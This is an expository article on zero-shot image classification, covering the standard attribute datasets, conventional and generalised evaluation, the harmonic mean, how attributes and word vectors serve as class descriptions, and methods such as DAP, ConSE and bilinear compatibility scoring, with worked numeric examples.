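# Zero-shot image classification through attributes and word vectors, and the gap between seen and unseen classes

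## The zero-shot task and how it is scored

Zero-shot image classification is the task of recognising images of classes for which a model had no labelled training images. Instead, the model has a description of each such class, usually a list of attributes (furry, striped, lives in water) or a vector of numbers derived from text. *A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (Pourpanah, Abdar and colleagues, 2020) uses the common example of the zebra. A child who has seen horses, and has heard that a zebra looks like a horse with black and white stripes, can recognise a zebra at first sight. To do the same, a classifier has to learn from images of other animals what stripes and a horse's body look like, then combine the two to recognise a zebra.

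The practical reason for zero-shot classification is that labelling images takes a lot of work. ImageNet, a photograph collection used to train many image classifiers, has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, but some classes contain a single image. Only an expert can label images of rare species. Describing a class takes less work, because someone writes the description once, however many images there are.

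### Origins

The idea is a little older than the term "zero-shot". *Generalizing to a zero-data task*, a talk by Larochelle, Bengio and Courville in August 2006, defined a zero-data task as one with no training data. *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) formalised the problem in general terms and showed that some generalisation is possible, using two character-recognition problems and a ranking problem from drug discovery.

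Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) extended the task to object recognition in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*. They put a layer of attributes between image and class. The system learns to detect the attributes, and a human-written list of attributes then defines each new class. They assembled Animals with Attributes for their experiments, a set of over 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes.

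The term "zero-shot learning" comes from a study of brain scans published the same year, *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues. The study used scans of nine people thinking about 60 concrete nouns, one at a time. Online workers described each noun by answering 218 questions, such as whether the thing is manmade and whether one can hold it. The researchers trained a model on 58 of the nouns and tested whether it could match the scans of the other two to the right words. It was right in 80.9% of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. When they replaced the human answers with counts of how often words occur together in a large body of text, accuracy fell to 69.7%, an early sign that the quality of the description matters a good deal.

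### The task stated exactly

In zero-shot classification, seen classes have labelled training images and unseen classes have none. Each class c, seen or unseen, has a class vector a_c of K numbers that describe it, and the space of these vectors is called the semantic space. The training data are N pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its label, always a seen class. The model must learn from these pairs to classify images of unseen classes. Most methods learn a compatibility score F(x, a_c), which measures how well the image fits the class vector, and predict the class with the highest score.

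The x in these pairs is usually a vector of visual features rather than the raw image. A neural network already trained to classify other photographs computes this vector, and the zero-shot method uses only the vector. For the benchmark that most later work adopted, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017, *Zero-Shot Learning*) took 2,048 numbers per image from the top layer of ResNet-101, a 101-layer network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, and left the network's weights unchanged.

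The simplest way from visual features to a class has two steps, and it is the one that Palatucci and colleagues used for the brain scans. The first is ridge regression. Stack the feature vectors of the training images as the rows of a matrix X, and stack the class vectors that belong to their labels as the rows of a matrix A. Ridge regression looks for a matrix of weights W that makes XW close to A, and adds a penalty λ on the squared size of the weights so that they do not grow large merely to fit noise. The solution has a closed form:

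W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀA

where I is the identity matrix. For a new image, multiplying its features by W gives a predicted list of attributes. The second step is nearest-neighbour search: measure the distance from the predicted vector to each candidate class vector and answer with the closest. Nothing in this step requires the closest class to have had training images.

Consider an example with two attributes, "shaped like a horse" and "striped". The seen classes are horse (1, 0) and tiger (0, 1), and the unseen classes are zebra (1, 1) and dolphin (0, 0). Suppose the regression maps a photograph of a zebra to (0.9, 0.4), which is about right for shape but too low for stripes. The distance is 0.61 to zebra and 0.98 to dolphin, so the classifier is right if these two are the only possible answers. But the distance to horse is 0.41, so the same prediction is wrong if horse is also a possible answer.

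### The standard datasets

Four image datasets with attributes recur throughout this literature. The counts below use the split into seen and unseen classes that Xian and colleagues proposed.

| Dataset | Subject | Attributes | Seen / unseen classes | Training images | Test images, seen / unseen | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 | animals | 85 | 40 / 10 | 23,527 | 5,882 / 7,913 | 37,322 |
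| CUB | bird species | 312 | 150 / 50 | 7,057 | 1,764 / 2,967 | 11,788 |
| SUN | types of scene | 102 | 645 / 72 | 10,320 | 2,580 / 1,440 | 14,340 |
| aPY | everyday objects and animals | 64 | 20 / 12 | 5,932 | 1,483 / 7,924 | 15,339 |

AWA2 replaces the 2009 animal photographs (now called AWA1), which researchers could not redistribute for copyright reasons. It keeps the same 50 classes and 85 attributes. Its attribute values derive from a table that the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues published in 1991, which records how strongly people associate each property with each animal. The values describe the species, so an image of a zebra lying in tall grass has the same attribute vector as one of a zebra in full view.

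The datasets pose different problems. AWA2 has almost 600 training images per seen class, while SUN has 16. The animals in AWA2 look quite unlike one another, but the birds in CUB may differ only in the colour of a wing bar or the shape of a bill. Random guessing among the unseen classes is right 10% of the time on AWA2 and 1.4% of the time on SUN, so accuracies on the two cannot be compared directly.

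Tuning settings such as λ on the unseen classes would defeat the purpose of the task, so Xian and colleagues set aside some of the seen classes for validation, 13 of the 40 in AWA2. The unseen classes must also be kept out of the data used to pretrain the network. ImageNet's training classes overlap with some of the animals in AWA2, so the dataset's download page from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA, 2017) tells users of pretrained features to keep to the new split.

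### Conventional and generalised tests

The conventional test uses only images from unseen classes and allows only those classes as answers. The generalised test adds images from seen classes and allows every class as an answer. The zebra above is classified correctly in the conventional test but not in the generalised one.

Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues argued in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016) that the generalised test is more realistic. Seen classes are often the common ones, and nobody tells a deployed system beforehand that the next picture shows an unseen class. Pourpanah and colleagues trace the setting to 2013 work by Richard Socher and colleagues, though Chao and colleagues point out that those experiments had only two or six unseen classes.

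The bias toward seen classes had already appeared in the brain-scan study. When Palatucci and colleagues held out one noun and had the model choose among all 60, including the 59 it had trained on, it picked the right word in 12 of 540 trials, against 9 expected by chance. With 941 nouns to choose from, it was right 26 times, even though more candidates should make the task harder. The longer list cannot have included all 59 training words, because a word that ranks first among 941 candidates also ranks first among any 60 of them that include it. The model was especially prone to choosing training words by mistake, and later image classifiers show the same bias on a larger scale.

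Zero-shot tasks also differ in what the model may use before the test. Inductive training uses no images of unseen classes, while transductive training adds unlabelled ones, from which a method can learn, for instance, that the unseen animals form ten clusters and where those clusters lie. Xian and colleagues re-ran a method that models each class as a Gaussian cloud of features, using the image features from its original publication. Transductive training raised its accuracy in the conventional test from 80.4% to 94.9% on AWA1 and from 56.6% to 63.8% on CUB.

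Pourpanah and colleagues consider the transductive setting impractical because it requires collecting images of every unseen class beforehand, and they note that some studies train on the same images they later test on. They also report a dispute about methods that use the class vectors of unseen classes during training but not their images. Some researchers call these methods "semantic transductive". Under the definition used here they are inductive, but they require the new classes to be known in advance. Whichever label is used, comparing an inductive score with a transductive one gives little evidence about which method is better.

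### Per-class accuracy and the harmonic mean

The usual measure is per-class accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. This matters because classes differ so much in size. AWA2 has 1,645 pictures of horses and 100 of moles, so a classifier that got every horse right and every mole wrong would score 94% over the images of those two classes but 50% per class. The difference is usually smaller in practice. Xian and colleagues found that one published result on AWA1, an accuracy of 84.7% over all images, came to 82.0% per class.

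The generalised test yields two such numbers. U is the per-class accuracy on images of unseen classes, and S is the per-class accuracy on images of seen classes, both with every class as a possible answer. Their harmonic mean combines them:

H = 2US / (U + S)

Xian and colleagues chose the harmonic mean of unseen-class accuracy (U) and seen-class accuracy (S) because a high S can hide a very low U in an ordinary average. One method they tested, ALE (attribute label embedding, which learns a compatibility score between visual features and attributes), reached U = 14.0% and S = 81.8% on AWA2. Its ordinary average is 47.9%, the same as for a classifier that gets 47.9% on both seen and unseen classes. The harmonic mean is 23.9% for ALE and 47.9% for the balanced classifier.

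The formula also implies that H is never more than twice the smaller of the two accuracies, so if U is zero, H is zero regardless of S. If ALE's accuracy on seen classes rose from 81.8% to 100%, H would rise by less than one point, to 24.6%. Adding the same 18.2 points to U instead would nearly double H, to 46.2%.

H does not show which of the two accuracies is lower, and its formula does not include accuracy in the conventional test. It is best read alongside U, S and the conventional accuracy.

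### Three meanings of "the gap"

The gap between seen and unseen classes can mean at least three different quantities, though writers speak of it as one. In what follows, C is the accuracy in the conventional test, and R is the accuracy of an ordinary classifier that was trained on labelled images of the unseen classes and chooses only among those classes.

- **S − U** is the difference between the two groups of images within the generalised test.
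- **C − U** is the accuracy that images of unseen classes lose when the seen classes become possible answers.
- **R − C** is the shortfall from ordinary supervised learning, the price of having a description in place of labelled images.

Three invented classifiers show that any one of these can be large while the other two are zero (all figures in per cent).

| Classifier | R | C | U | S | S − U | C − U | R − C |
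|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Classifier A often mistakes unseen classes for seen ones and seen classes for unseen ones, so it does equally badly on both groups. Classifier B never confuses the two groups, but its unseen classes are birds so alike that it could not separate them even with labelled photographs. Classifier C's seen classes happen to be hard. Its unseen classes would be easy with labels, but its class vectors describe them poorly.

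S − U and C − U also differ in real results. On SUN, ALE had C = 58.1%, U = 21.8% and S = 33.1%. Its S − U was 11.3 points, much smaller than the 67.8 points on AWA2. Yet adding the seen classes as possible answers lowered ALE's accuracy on unseen classes by 36.3 points on SUN, well over half of its conventional accuracy, and by 48.5 points on AWA2. The small S − U on SUN is largely due to a low S, which is not surprising with 717 possible answers and 16 training images per seen class.

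Figures for R are scarcer because the benchmark's tables do not include it, but the 2009 animal experiments offer a comparison. According to Gao's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, the better of Lampert and colleagues' two methods reached 40.5%, where chance was 10%, and ordinary multi-class classification reached 65.9%. The gap was about 25 points with no seen classes among the possible answers, though the image features of the time were weaker. Chao and colleagues instead replaced the class vectors with idealised ones made from the visual features of each class. Existing methods performed far below what those vectors allowed, which suggests that the descriptions are a large part of the problem.

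The last two gaps, C − U and R − C, sum to R − U, the gap between the generalised test and supervised recognition of the unseen classes. A remedy may reduce only one of them. For example, lowering the scores of all seen classes far enough raises U to C, but it also lowers S and leaves R − C unchanged.

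## Attributes and word vectors as descriptions of classes

A zero-shot model's only information about an unseen class is the class vector. If a difference between two classes is missing from their vectors, training on other classes cannot make up for it. Class vectors come from human judgements, from the text in which class names occur, from written descriptions or from images. These sources vary widely in cost and in how much information they contain about a class's appearance.

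### Attributes

An attribute is a nameable property that several classes can share, such as "striped" or "orange bill". In a binary attribute vector, each number is 1 if the class has the property and 0 if it does not. A continuous vector instead gives the degree to which the class has each property, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Akata, Reed and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with the attribute "big". Binary values of 0 for rat, 0 for monkey and 1 for whale make the rat and the monkey equally big. Continuous values of 2, 10 and 90 distinguish all three and show that the whale is much bigger than the others.

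In *Prototype-Guided Curriculum Learning for Zero-Shot Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that subjective bias can affect the human associations behind AWA2's values. For CUB, annotators marked attributes on individual photographs. The class value for an attribute is the share of the class's photographs marked with it, and this share is subject to statistical error.

AWA2 needs far fewer attribute annotations than CUB. It has 50 classes and 85 attributes, which makes 4,250 values. CUB's attributes are annotated for each photograph, and its 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes make about 3.7 million entries, so describing the birds took far more work than labelling them. Annotating each photograph also means that the vectors of CUB's unseen species come from photographs of those species, even though the classifier never receives those photographs in training.

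Similar species take a lot of work to describe because telling them apart requires many specific attributes. Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MADS*, add that every new class needs its own attribute values and sometimes new attributes.

### Word vectors and hierarchies

A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that an algorithm computes for a word from a large body of text. Word2Vec trains a small neural network to predict either the words around a given word or the word from its surroundings. The weights the network learns for a word become its vector. GloVe starts from counts of how often words occur near each other and fits vectors whose dot products reflect those counts. With both methods, words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. Nobody has to describe the classes, so each class takes almost no manual work.

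A word vector reflects what people write about a class, and much of that is not about appearance, though some of it is still visible in photographs. When Akata and colleagues ranked test images by their fit to "chimpanzee", the top images using attributes showed chimpanzees in trees, while the top image using GloVe showed a group of chimpanzees. For "seal", images with icy surroundings ranked higher using GloVe.

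Class names that are phrases, such as "black-footed albatross", can also cause problems for word vectors. Akata and colleagues therefore replaced each bird's common name with its scientific name throughout the Wikipedia text before computing the vectors. They could not do this for dog breeds, which all belong to one species.

They also tested two simpler kinds of vector. A bag of words counts how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in the Wikipedia article about the class. A hierarchical vector lists how close the class is to every other class in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. This vector carries visual information only to the extent that neighbours in the hierarchy look alike.

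### Written descriptions

An encyclopedia article contains more visual detail than a name, but it also covers sounds, diet and internal organs. Qu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to clean up such articles. They asked it five times which visual aspects help to identify, for example, a bird, and kept the aspects that appeared in all five answers. GPT-4 then sorted each article into paragraphs by aspect, such as shape or colour, and left out anything that didn't fit. It also added detail to thin paragraphs. This took about 1.2 minutes of computing per class. The added detail relies on the model's own knowledge, and *Semantic-Inductive Attribute Selection for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) warns that descriptions written by language models often contain invented details, known as hallucinations.

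Cleaner text improved accuracy. When Qu and colleagues gave the edited articles to I2DFormer, an existing classifier that matches words to image regions, its harmonic mean H rose from 72.7% to 78.6% on AWA2 and from 46.7% to 48.8% on CUB.

The method used to convert an article into numbers also affects the results. In the conventional test on CUB, weighted word counts (TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight) reached 39.9%, while MPNet, a neural text encoder, reached 25.8%. On AWA2, MPNet did better, with 61.8% against 46.4% for TF-IDF. One possible reason is that a single rare word, such as the name of a marking, can distinguish two birds, and a general summary of the article's meaning can lose that detail.

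A description may also help merely because it includes the class name. Qu and colleagues tested this by replacing the name with a general word such as "bird". On the CUB bird dataset, H (the harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy) for their own classifier fell from 57.2% to 50.4%, so most of its accuracy came from the rest of the description. One method based on the vision-language model CLIP depended far more on the name, and its H fell from 57.1% to 4.1%.

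### Vectors learned from images

Class vectors can also come from images of the seen classes. *Interpretable Zero-shot Learning with Infinite Class Concepts* (2025) describes one such method, VGSE, which learns its vectors from small patches of seen-class images. It then estimates the vector of an unseen class from those of seen classes with similar names. The dimensions are therefore visual, but the only information specific to the unseen class is its name.

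Published results collected by Wang and colleagues show that accuracy falls much more on CUB, a dataset of similar bird classes, than on AWA2 when VGSE vectors replace human attributes. APN, a classifier that locates attributes in the image, had a conventional accuracy of 68.4% on AWA2 and 72.0% on CUB with human attributes, compared with 64.0% and 28.9% with VGSE vectors. The figures come from separate publications, so other details may differ, but the 43-point loss on CUB is too large for those details to explain.

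### Comparisons that change only the class vector

Akata and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison, keeping the image features and scoring method fixed and changing only the class vector. They used AWA1, CUB and a set of 113 dog breeds. No attributes existed for the dog breeds, 28 of which were unseen. The table gives percentage accuracy in the conventional test.

| Class vector | AWA1 | CUB | Dogs |
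|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous attributes | 66.7 | 50.1 | none |
| Binary attributes | 52.0 | 37.8 | none |
| Word2Vec | 51.2 | 28.4 | 19.6 |
| GloVe | 58.8 | 24.2 | 17.8 |
| Bag of words | 44.9 | 22.1 | 33.0 |
| WordNet hierarchy | 51.2 | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| Random guessing | 10.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

Continuous attributes gave the highest accuracy on both datasets that had them, and their lead was larger on CUB, where the classes are more similar. They beat the best text vector by 8 points on AWA1 and by almost 22 on CUB. Binary attributes did worse than GloVe on AWA1 but better than every automatic vector on CUB. Rounding the continuous attributes to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy by 14.7 points on AWA1 and 12.3 on CUB, so much of the value of human attributes comes from recording how strongly each one applies to a class.

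Text vectors still contain information that attributes lack. Combining continuous attributes with GloVe and WordNet raised accuracy to 73.9% on AWA1, but only to 51.7% on CUB. A small specialised corpus was less useful than a large general one. Word2Vec reached 22.5% on CUB when trained on 50 megabytes of writing about birds, and 28.4% when trained on 40 gigabytes of Wikipedia.

The AWA1 figures are probably too high because they predate the split that keeps ImageNet's training classes out of the unseen classes. But all the vectors were tested with the same image features, so any inflation affects their ranking less.

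*GenZSL* (2025) reports a newer comparison using f-VAEGAN, a model that generates artificial image features from a class vector. Replacing expert attributes with vectors that CLIP's text encoder computes from class names lowered conventional accuracy from 64.7% to 45.2% on SUN and from 71.1% to about 67% on AWA2. In the generalised test on SUN, U fell from 45.1% to 32.4% and S from 38.0% to 34.3%. As in the older comparison, the loss was small on AWA2, whose animals look quite different from one another, and large on SUN, which has many similar classes.

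GenZSL reached 73.5% accuracy on SUN and 92.2% on AWA2 with the same kind of name vectors, more than f-VAEGAN achieved with expert attributes. How useful a class vector is therefore depends on the method that uses it. CLIP's text encoder learned from captioned images, so its vector for a name may reflect pictures of the class.

### Word vectors on ImageNet

No attributes exist for all of ImageNet's classes, so Xian and colleagues used Word2Vec vectors when they tested ten methods on it in 2017. The methods were trained on 1,000 classes and tested on others. In the easiest of the tests based on distance in ImageNet's hierarchy, the 1,509 test classes were at most two steps from a training class. The best method, SYNC, which builds classifiers for new classes by combining learned base classifiers, got 9.26% right. Its accuracy was 2.29% on the 7,678 classes within three steps and 0.96% on all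 20,000 remaining classes.

These figures are far above chance, which is about 0.07% for 1,509 classes and 0.005% for 20,000, but they are too low for most practical uses. The number of candidate classes explains only part of the low accuracy. SYNC got 15.83% on the 500 classes with the most images and 5.83% on the 500 with the fewest, which tend to be narrower categories. Xian and colleagues concluded that the type of class matters more than the number of classes. The method that models each class as a Gaussian distribution had ranked first on the attribute datasets, but it got only 1.45% on the two-step classes. Xian and colleagues suggested that generative methods may need a strong class vector such as attributes.

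Since then, text encoders trained together with images have largely replaced Word2Vec, and language models can describe any named class. The gains reported for GenZSL and for edited articles show that text is now much more useful for describing classes than it was in 2017. However, those results come from datasets with at most 717 classes, so they do not show what accuracy on all 20,000 would be today.

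### How much a better class vector could help

Poor accuracy on unseen classes could be due to the class vectors or to the method that learns from them. Chao and colleagues separated the two with the idealised class vectors mentioned earlier. They replaced each class's attributes or word vector with the average of the visual features of its training images, 1,024 numbers from the network GoogLeNet. The zero-shot method, an early version of SYNC, still learned only from images of seen classes. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on labelled images of all classes.

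The experiment used AWA1, CUB and ImageNet-2K, which consists of 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen ImageNet classes. The metric is the area under a curve that plots accuracy on seen-class images against accuracy on unseen-class images, as one subtracts increasing constants from the classifier's scores for seen classes. A perfect classifier has an area of 1. Since the curve covers all such constants, a uniform bias toward seen classes does not reduce the area.

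| Class vector | AWA1 | CUB | ImageNet-2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attributes (AWA1, CUB) or Word2Vec (ImageNet-2K) | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Average of 2 images | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Average of 10 images | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Average of all training images | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary classifier trained on all classes | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

On CUB, 312 human attributes worked as well as two photographs per species. On ImageNet-2K, word vectors did worse than one photograph per class, which scored 0.08. Replacing attributes with idealised vectors closed 80% of the gap to ordinary supervised learning on CUB and about 58% on AWA1. Replacing word vectors with idealised ones closed about 68% of the gap on ImageNet-2K. By this measure, most of the loss comes from the class vectors, and the rest comes from having to infer a classifier from a vector, even a very good one.

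On the full ImageNet, idealised vectors raised the score elevenfold, from 0.006 to 0.067. The score is still low, so poor word vectors cannot be the only reason this test is hard.

The experiment does not establish a strict upper bound, because an average is not necessarily the best possible vector and another zero-shot method might use it better. The gain may also overstate the value of better information. The averages come from the same network as the image features, so an image is easier to match to them than to 85 human judgements. Averaging a class's images requires knowing which images show it, so the idealised vectors are a diagnostic tool and not a zero-shot method.

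### Classes with the same attributes

Suppose we add a donkey class to the earlier example, which uses the attributes "shaped like a horse" and "striped". Its vector is (1, 0), the same as the horse's. A compatibility score depends on the class only through its vector, so every image gets the same score for donkey as for horse. If the classifier breaks the tie by a fixed rule or at random, its average accuracy over the two classes cannot exceed 50%, however many images of other animals it trains on. Separating the two classes requires another attribute, such as "long ears".

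Near-ties are more common in practice. *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a pair of classes that look markedly different but have nearly identical attributes. The images contain plenty of information to separate such a pair, but the model must use the small difference between their class vectors. In the earlier example, the regression predicted 0.4 for a zebra's stripes where the class vector had 1. A much smaller error would confuse two classes whose vectors differ by a few hundredths.

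### Attributes that no photograph shows

Some AWA2 attributes are not visual. Zhang, Sun and Lyu (2026), in *SAGE*, mapped which parts of an image their classifier used for three of these attributes. It used the body of a horse for "fast", a rat and its surroundings for "smelly", and the place where a dolphin and a person interact for "smart". The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier captures meaning beyond appearance.

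A simpler explanation is that the model learned visible features that correlate with the attribute among the seen classes. Such features can be useful, since long legs do go with speed in many animals, but the correlation may not hold for an unseen class. For example, associating "smart" with a dolphin beside a person would not help a model recognize a chimpanzee in a tree as smart. Three chosen images are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

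Qu and colleagues tested the equivalent problem in text. When they trained their classifier to focus on non-visual words, H on CUB fell from 57.2% to 49.2%. Using only the visual words lowered H almost as much, to 50.6%, which they attribute to lost context. A word such as "black" means little without the name of the body part it describes.

### One vector for a varied class

AWA2 describes all collies with a single vector, which has a high value for "black" and a low one for "orange". Pu and colleagues point out that this fits a black-and-white Border Collie but not an orange Rough Collie. The same mismatch arises when part of an animal is out of view. Wang and colleagues show three photographs of a bird, the rhinoceros auklet, in which the tail is hidden, although all three have the same values for tail attributes.

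Giving every image in a class the same attribute value can cause errors on unseen classes. In a hypothetical training set, 100 photographs of collies, 50 with black fur and 50 with orange fur, all have the value 0.9 for "black". Another 50 photographs show a second seen class that is always orange and has the value 0. If fur colour is the only visual feature, least-squares regression predicts the average value for each colour, which is 0.9 for black fur and (50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0) / 100 = 0.45 for orange fur. The model will then predict 0.45 for "black" for an orange animal from an unseen class whose true value is 0.

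Wang and colleagues address the problem by changing the order of learning. Early in training, they give more weight to images whose predicted attributes agree with the class vector, and they increase the influence of poorly matching images later. An orange collie, for example, would count for less at first.

The method also corrects the class vectors. After a number of training rounds, each seen class's vector becomes β times the old vector plus (1 − β) times the average prediction for its images. An unseen class has no training images, so its correction uses the predictions for the seen classes most similar to it. The best β on SUN and CUB was 0.995, which changes the vectors very slowly.

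Together the two steps raised H from 69.0% to 71.6% on AWA2, from 52.2% to 54.1% on SUN and from 66.3% to 70.4% on CUB. Each step also helped by itself. But on SUN, conventional accuracy fell from 72.6% to 72.3%, so the gain there did not come from telling unseen classes apart more accurately. The correction for unseen classes relies on averages over similar seen classes, so it cannot supply a trait that only the unseen class has.

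Pu and colleagues replace the single vector with a distribution. For each attribute j of a class, a network computes a mean μ and a spread σ from the class vector, and the varied value is

ã_j = a_j + λΔ_j

where a_j is the original value, λ is a small constant, and Δ_j is a random number with mean μ and standard deviation (1 − d_j)σ. The number d_j is larger for attributes on which the seen classes differ more, so attributes that separate classes well vary less. On AWA2, size varied little and coat pattern varied more. A generator then produces artificial image features from many such varied vectors.

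With the rest of the method unchanged, varied vectors raised H from 72.5% to 83.5% on AWA2 and from 73.1% to 77.4% on CUB, but only from 55.8% to 56.3% on SUN. However, the spread for an unseen class depends only on its class vector, so the method can only apply patterns of variation learned from the seen classes. It cannot detect, for example, that a particular unseen animal comes in two colours.

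### Attributes of unequal granularity

Most methods treat a class vector as a flat list, although its entries describe different kinds of things. In AWA2, "big" describes the whole animal, "desert" describes its surroundings, and "paws" describes a small part of the image. *Class Semantic Attribute Perception Guided Zero-Shot Learning* (Yue, Cui and colleagues, 2025) matches attributes to both the whole image and separate regions.

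Zhang and colleagues divide the attributes into global, context and local groups, each with image features at a matching scale. When the classifier gets a training image wrong, their method checks which group's predictions fit a wrong class better than the right one. It then pulls only that group's features toward a stored example of the right class that the model classified with high confidence.

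SAGE reached an H of 82.4% on AWA2, 76.3% on CUB and 57.4% on SUN. Without the targeted correction, H fell to 74.1%, 71.8% and 48.2%, so correcting the responsible group helps a good deal. The effect of the grouping itself is less clear, because none of the reported ablations removes only the grouping. People still have to choose the groups by hand, and Zhang and colleagues name automatic grouping as the next step.

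## How a model trained on seen classes scores an unseen one

Zero-shot methods differ mainly in what they learn from the seen classes to score the unseen ones. Some learn a detector for each attribute, some learn an ordinary classifier of the seen classes, and some learn a matrix that connects visual features to class vectors.

A small example with three attributes is enough to compare them.

| Class | Hooves | Stripes | Black-and-white |
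|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (seen) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiger (seen) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Panda (seen) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra (unseen) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skunk (unseen) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model maps a photograph of a zebra to the attribute values (0.6, 0.5, 0.3). The squared distance to the zebra's class vector is 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.90, and to the skunk's it is 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.7² = 1.10. The model therefore classifies the photograph correctly in the conventional test, which allows only unseen classes as answers. The horse, a seen class, is closer than either, at 0.50, so the model would misclassify the photograph if seen classes were also allowed.

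Zebras and skunks both have stripes and black-and-white colouring, so these two attributes add the same 0.74 to each distance, and only the hoof value affects the answer. Any hoof value above 0.5 gives "zebra", however poorly the model predicts the other two attributes. A correct answer in the conventional test is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts all the attributes well.

### Separate attribute detectors

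The better of the two methods that Lampert and colleagues proposed in 2009 is direct attribute prediction (DAP). It gives every training photograph the binary attributes of its class, so each horse photograph becomes an example of "hooves" and each tiger photograph a counterexample. It then trains one classifier per attribute, which estimates the probability that an image has the attribute. In the notation of Xian and colleagues, the score of class c multiplies the results over all M attributes:

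score(c) = ∏ₘ p(aₘ = a_cm | x) / p(aₘ = a_cm)

The numerator is the probability that image x has class c's value for attribute m. The denominator is how common that value is among the seen classes, so evidence for a rare value counts for more than evidence for a common one.

This calculation treats the example's 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 as probabilities. Each attribute is present in one of the three seen classes, so the denominator is 1/3 for a present attribute and 2/3 for an absent one. The zebra's score is 1.8 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 2.43. The skunk's is 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.81, a third as much.

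Multiplying the probabilities treats the attributes as independent, which they rarely are. *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning* (Romera-Paredes and Torr, 2015) gives "terrestrial" and "farm" as an example of attributes that are not independent. Suppose the zebra example had a fourth attribute, "long face", which horses and zebras have and the other animals lack. If its detector responded to the same part of the picture and also returned 0.6, the zebra's score would rise from 3 times the skunk's to 9 times, even though the photograph contained no new evidence.

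DAP also treats every detector as equally reliable. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, instead measured how often each detector errs and used these statistics to train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the class. Romera-Paredes and Torr's comparison reports 43.0% for this method on AWA1, against 40.5% for DAP. They also point out that training the forest requires the class vectors of the unseen classes, so the method works only when the new classes are fixed in advance.

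### A weighted mix of seen classes

Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*, proposed a method called ConSE that trains nothing beyond an ordinary classifier of the seen classes. For a new image, it takes the T likeliest seen classes c₁, …, c_T and averages their class vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

f(x) = (1/Z) Σₜ p(cₜ | x) a_cₜ

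where Z is the sum of the T probabilities. The answer is the unseen class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to f(x), which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. If the classifier is torn between lion and tiger, for example, the average lies between the two and probably near "liger", a cross between them.

If the classifier gives the zebra photograph probabilities of 0.6 for horse, 0.25 for tiger and 0.15 for panda, the mix of their vectors is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). Its cosine similarity is 0.87 to zebra and 0.42 to skunk. Any mix of these three seen classes has entries that sum to 1, so it cannot equal the zebra's (1, 1, 1). But cosine similarity ignores length, so an even mix of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would match the zebra perfectly.

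Mixing adds little to the accuracy of ConSE's first guess. Norouzi and colleagues tested the method on 1,589 unseen ImageNet classes close to the training classes in the hierarchy. Its first guess was correct for 9.4% of images with T = 10 and 9.3% with T = 1. With T = 1 there is no mixing, so every image that the classifier takes for a horse gets the unseen class nearest to "horse". Mixing helped more when the method gave 20 guesses, which included the correct class for 41.8% of images with T = 10 and 38.7% with T = 1.

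Indirect attribute prediction (IAP), the other 2009 method from Lampert and colleagues, also starts from a classifier of seen classes. It averages the seen classes' attributes, weighted by the class probabilities, then applies DAP's formula to the result.

### A learned bilinear score

The most widely used approach learns the compatibility score directly. With d visual features and K attributes, the score is

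F(x, a_c) = xᵀWa_c = Σᵢ Σₖ xᵢ Wᵢₖ a_ck

where W is a d × K matrix of learned weights. The score is called bilinear because it is linear in the features and also linear in the class vector. With the benchmark's features, W has 2,048 × 85 = 174,080 weights on AWA2, however many classes there are.

In the formula xᵀWa_c, the product xᵀW is a list of K attribute scores for the image, which the method compares with the class vector a_c. Equivalently, the product Wa_c is a list of d weights, one per visual feature, which is an ordinary linear classifier for class c. Multiplying W by a new class vector therefore adds a class without any images of it or further training.

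In the example, W has one column for each attribute. The zebra's classifier is the sum of all three columns, and the skunk's is the sum of the columns for stripes and black-and-white colouring. Each seen class has a single attribute, so the column for hooves is also the classifier for horses. The zebra's score is therefore the sum of the horse, tiger and panda scores, 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4, and the skunk's is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

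A plain dot product favours classes with many attributes. If a photograph of a skunk gives attribute scores of (0.2, 0.6, 0.7), the zebra class scores 1.5 and the skunk class only 1.3. Dividing each class vector by its length changes the scores to 0.87 for the zebra and 0.92 for the skunk, so the image is correctly classified as a skunk. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015) found in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* that this normalisation raised accuracy from 44.9% to 48.5% on AWA1 and from 22.7% to 26.9% on CUB.

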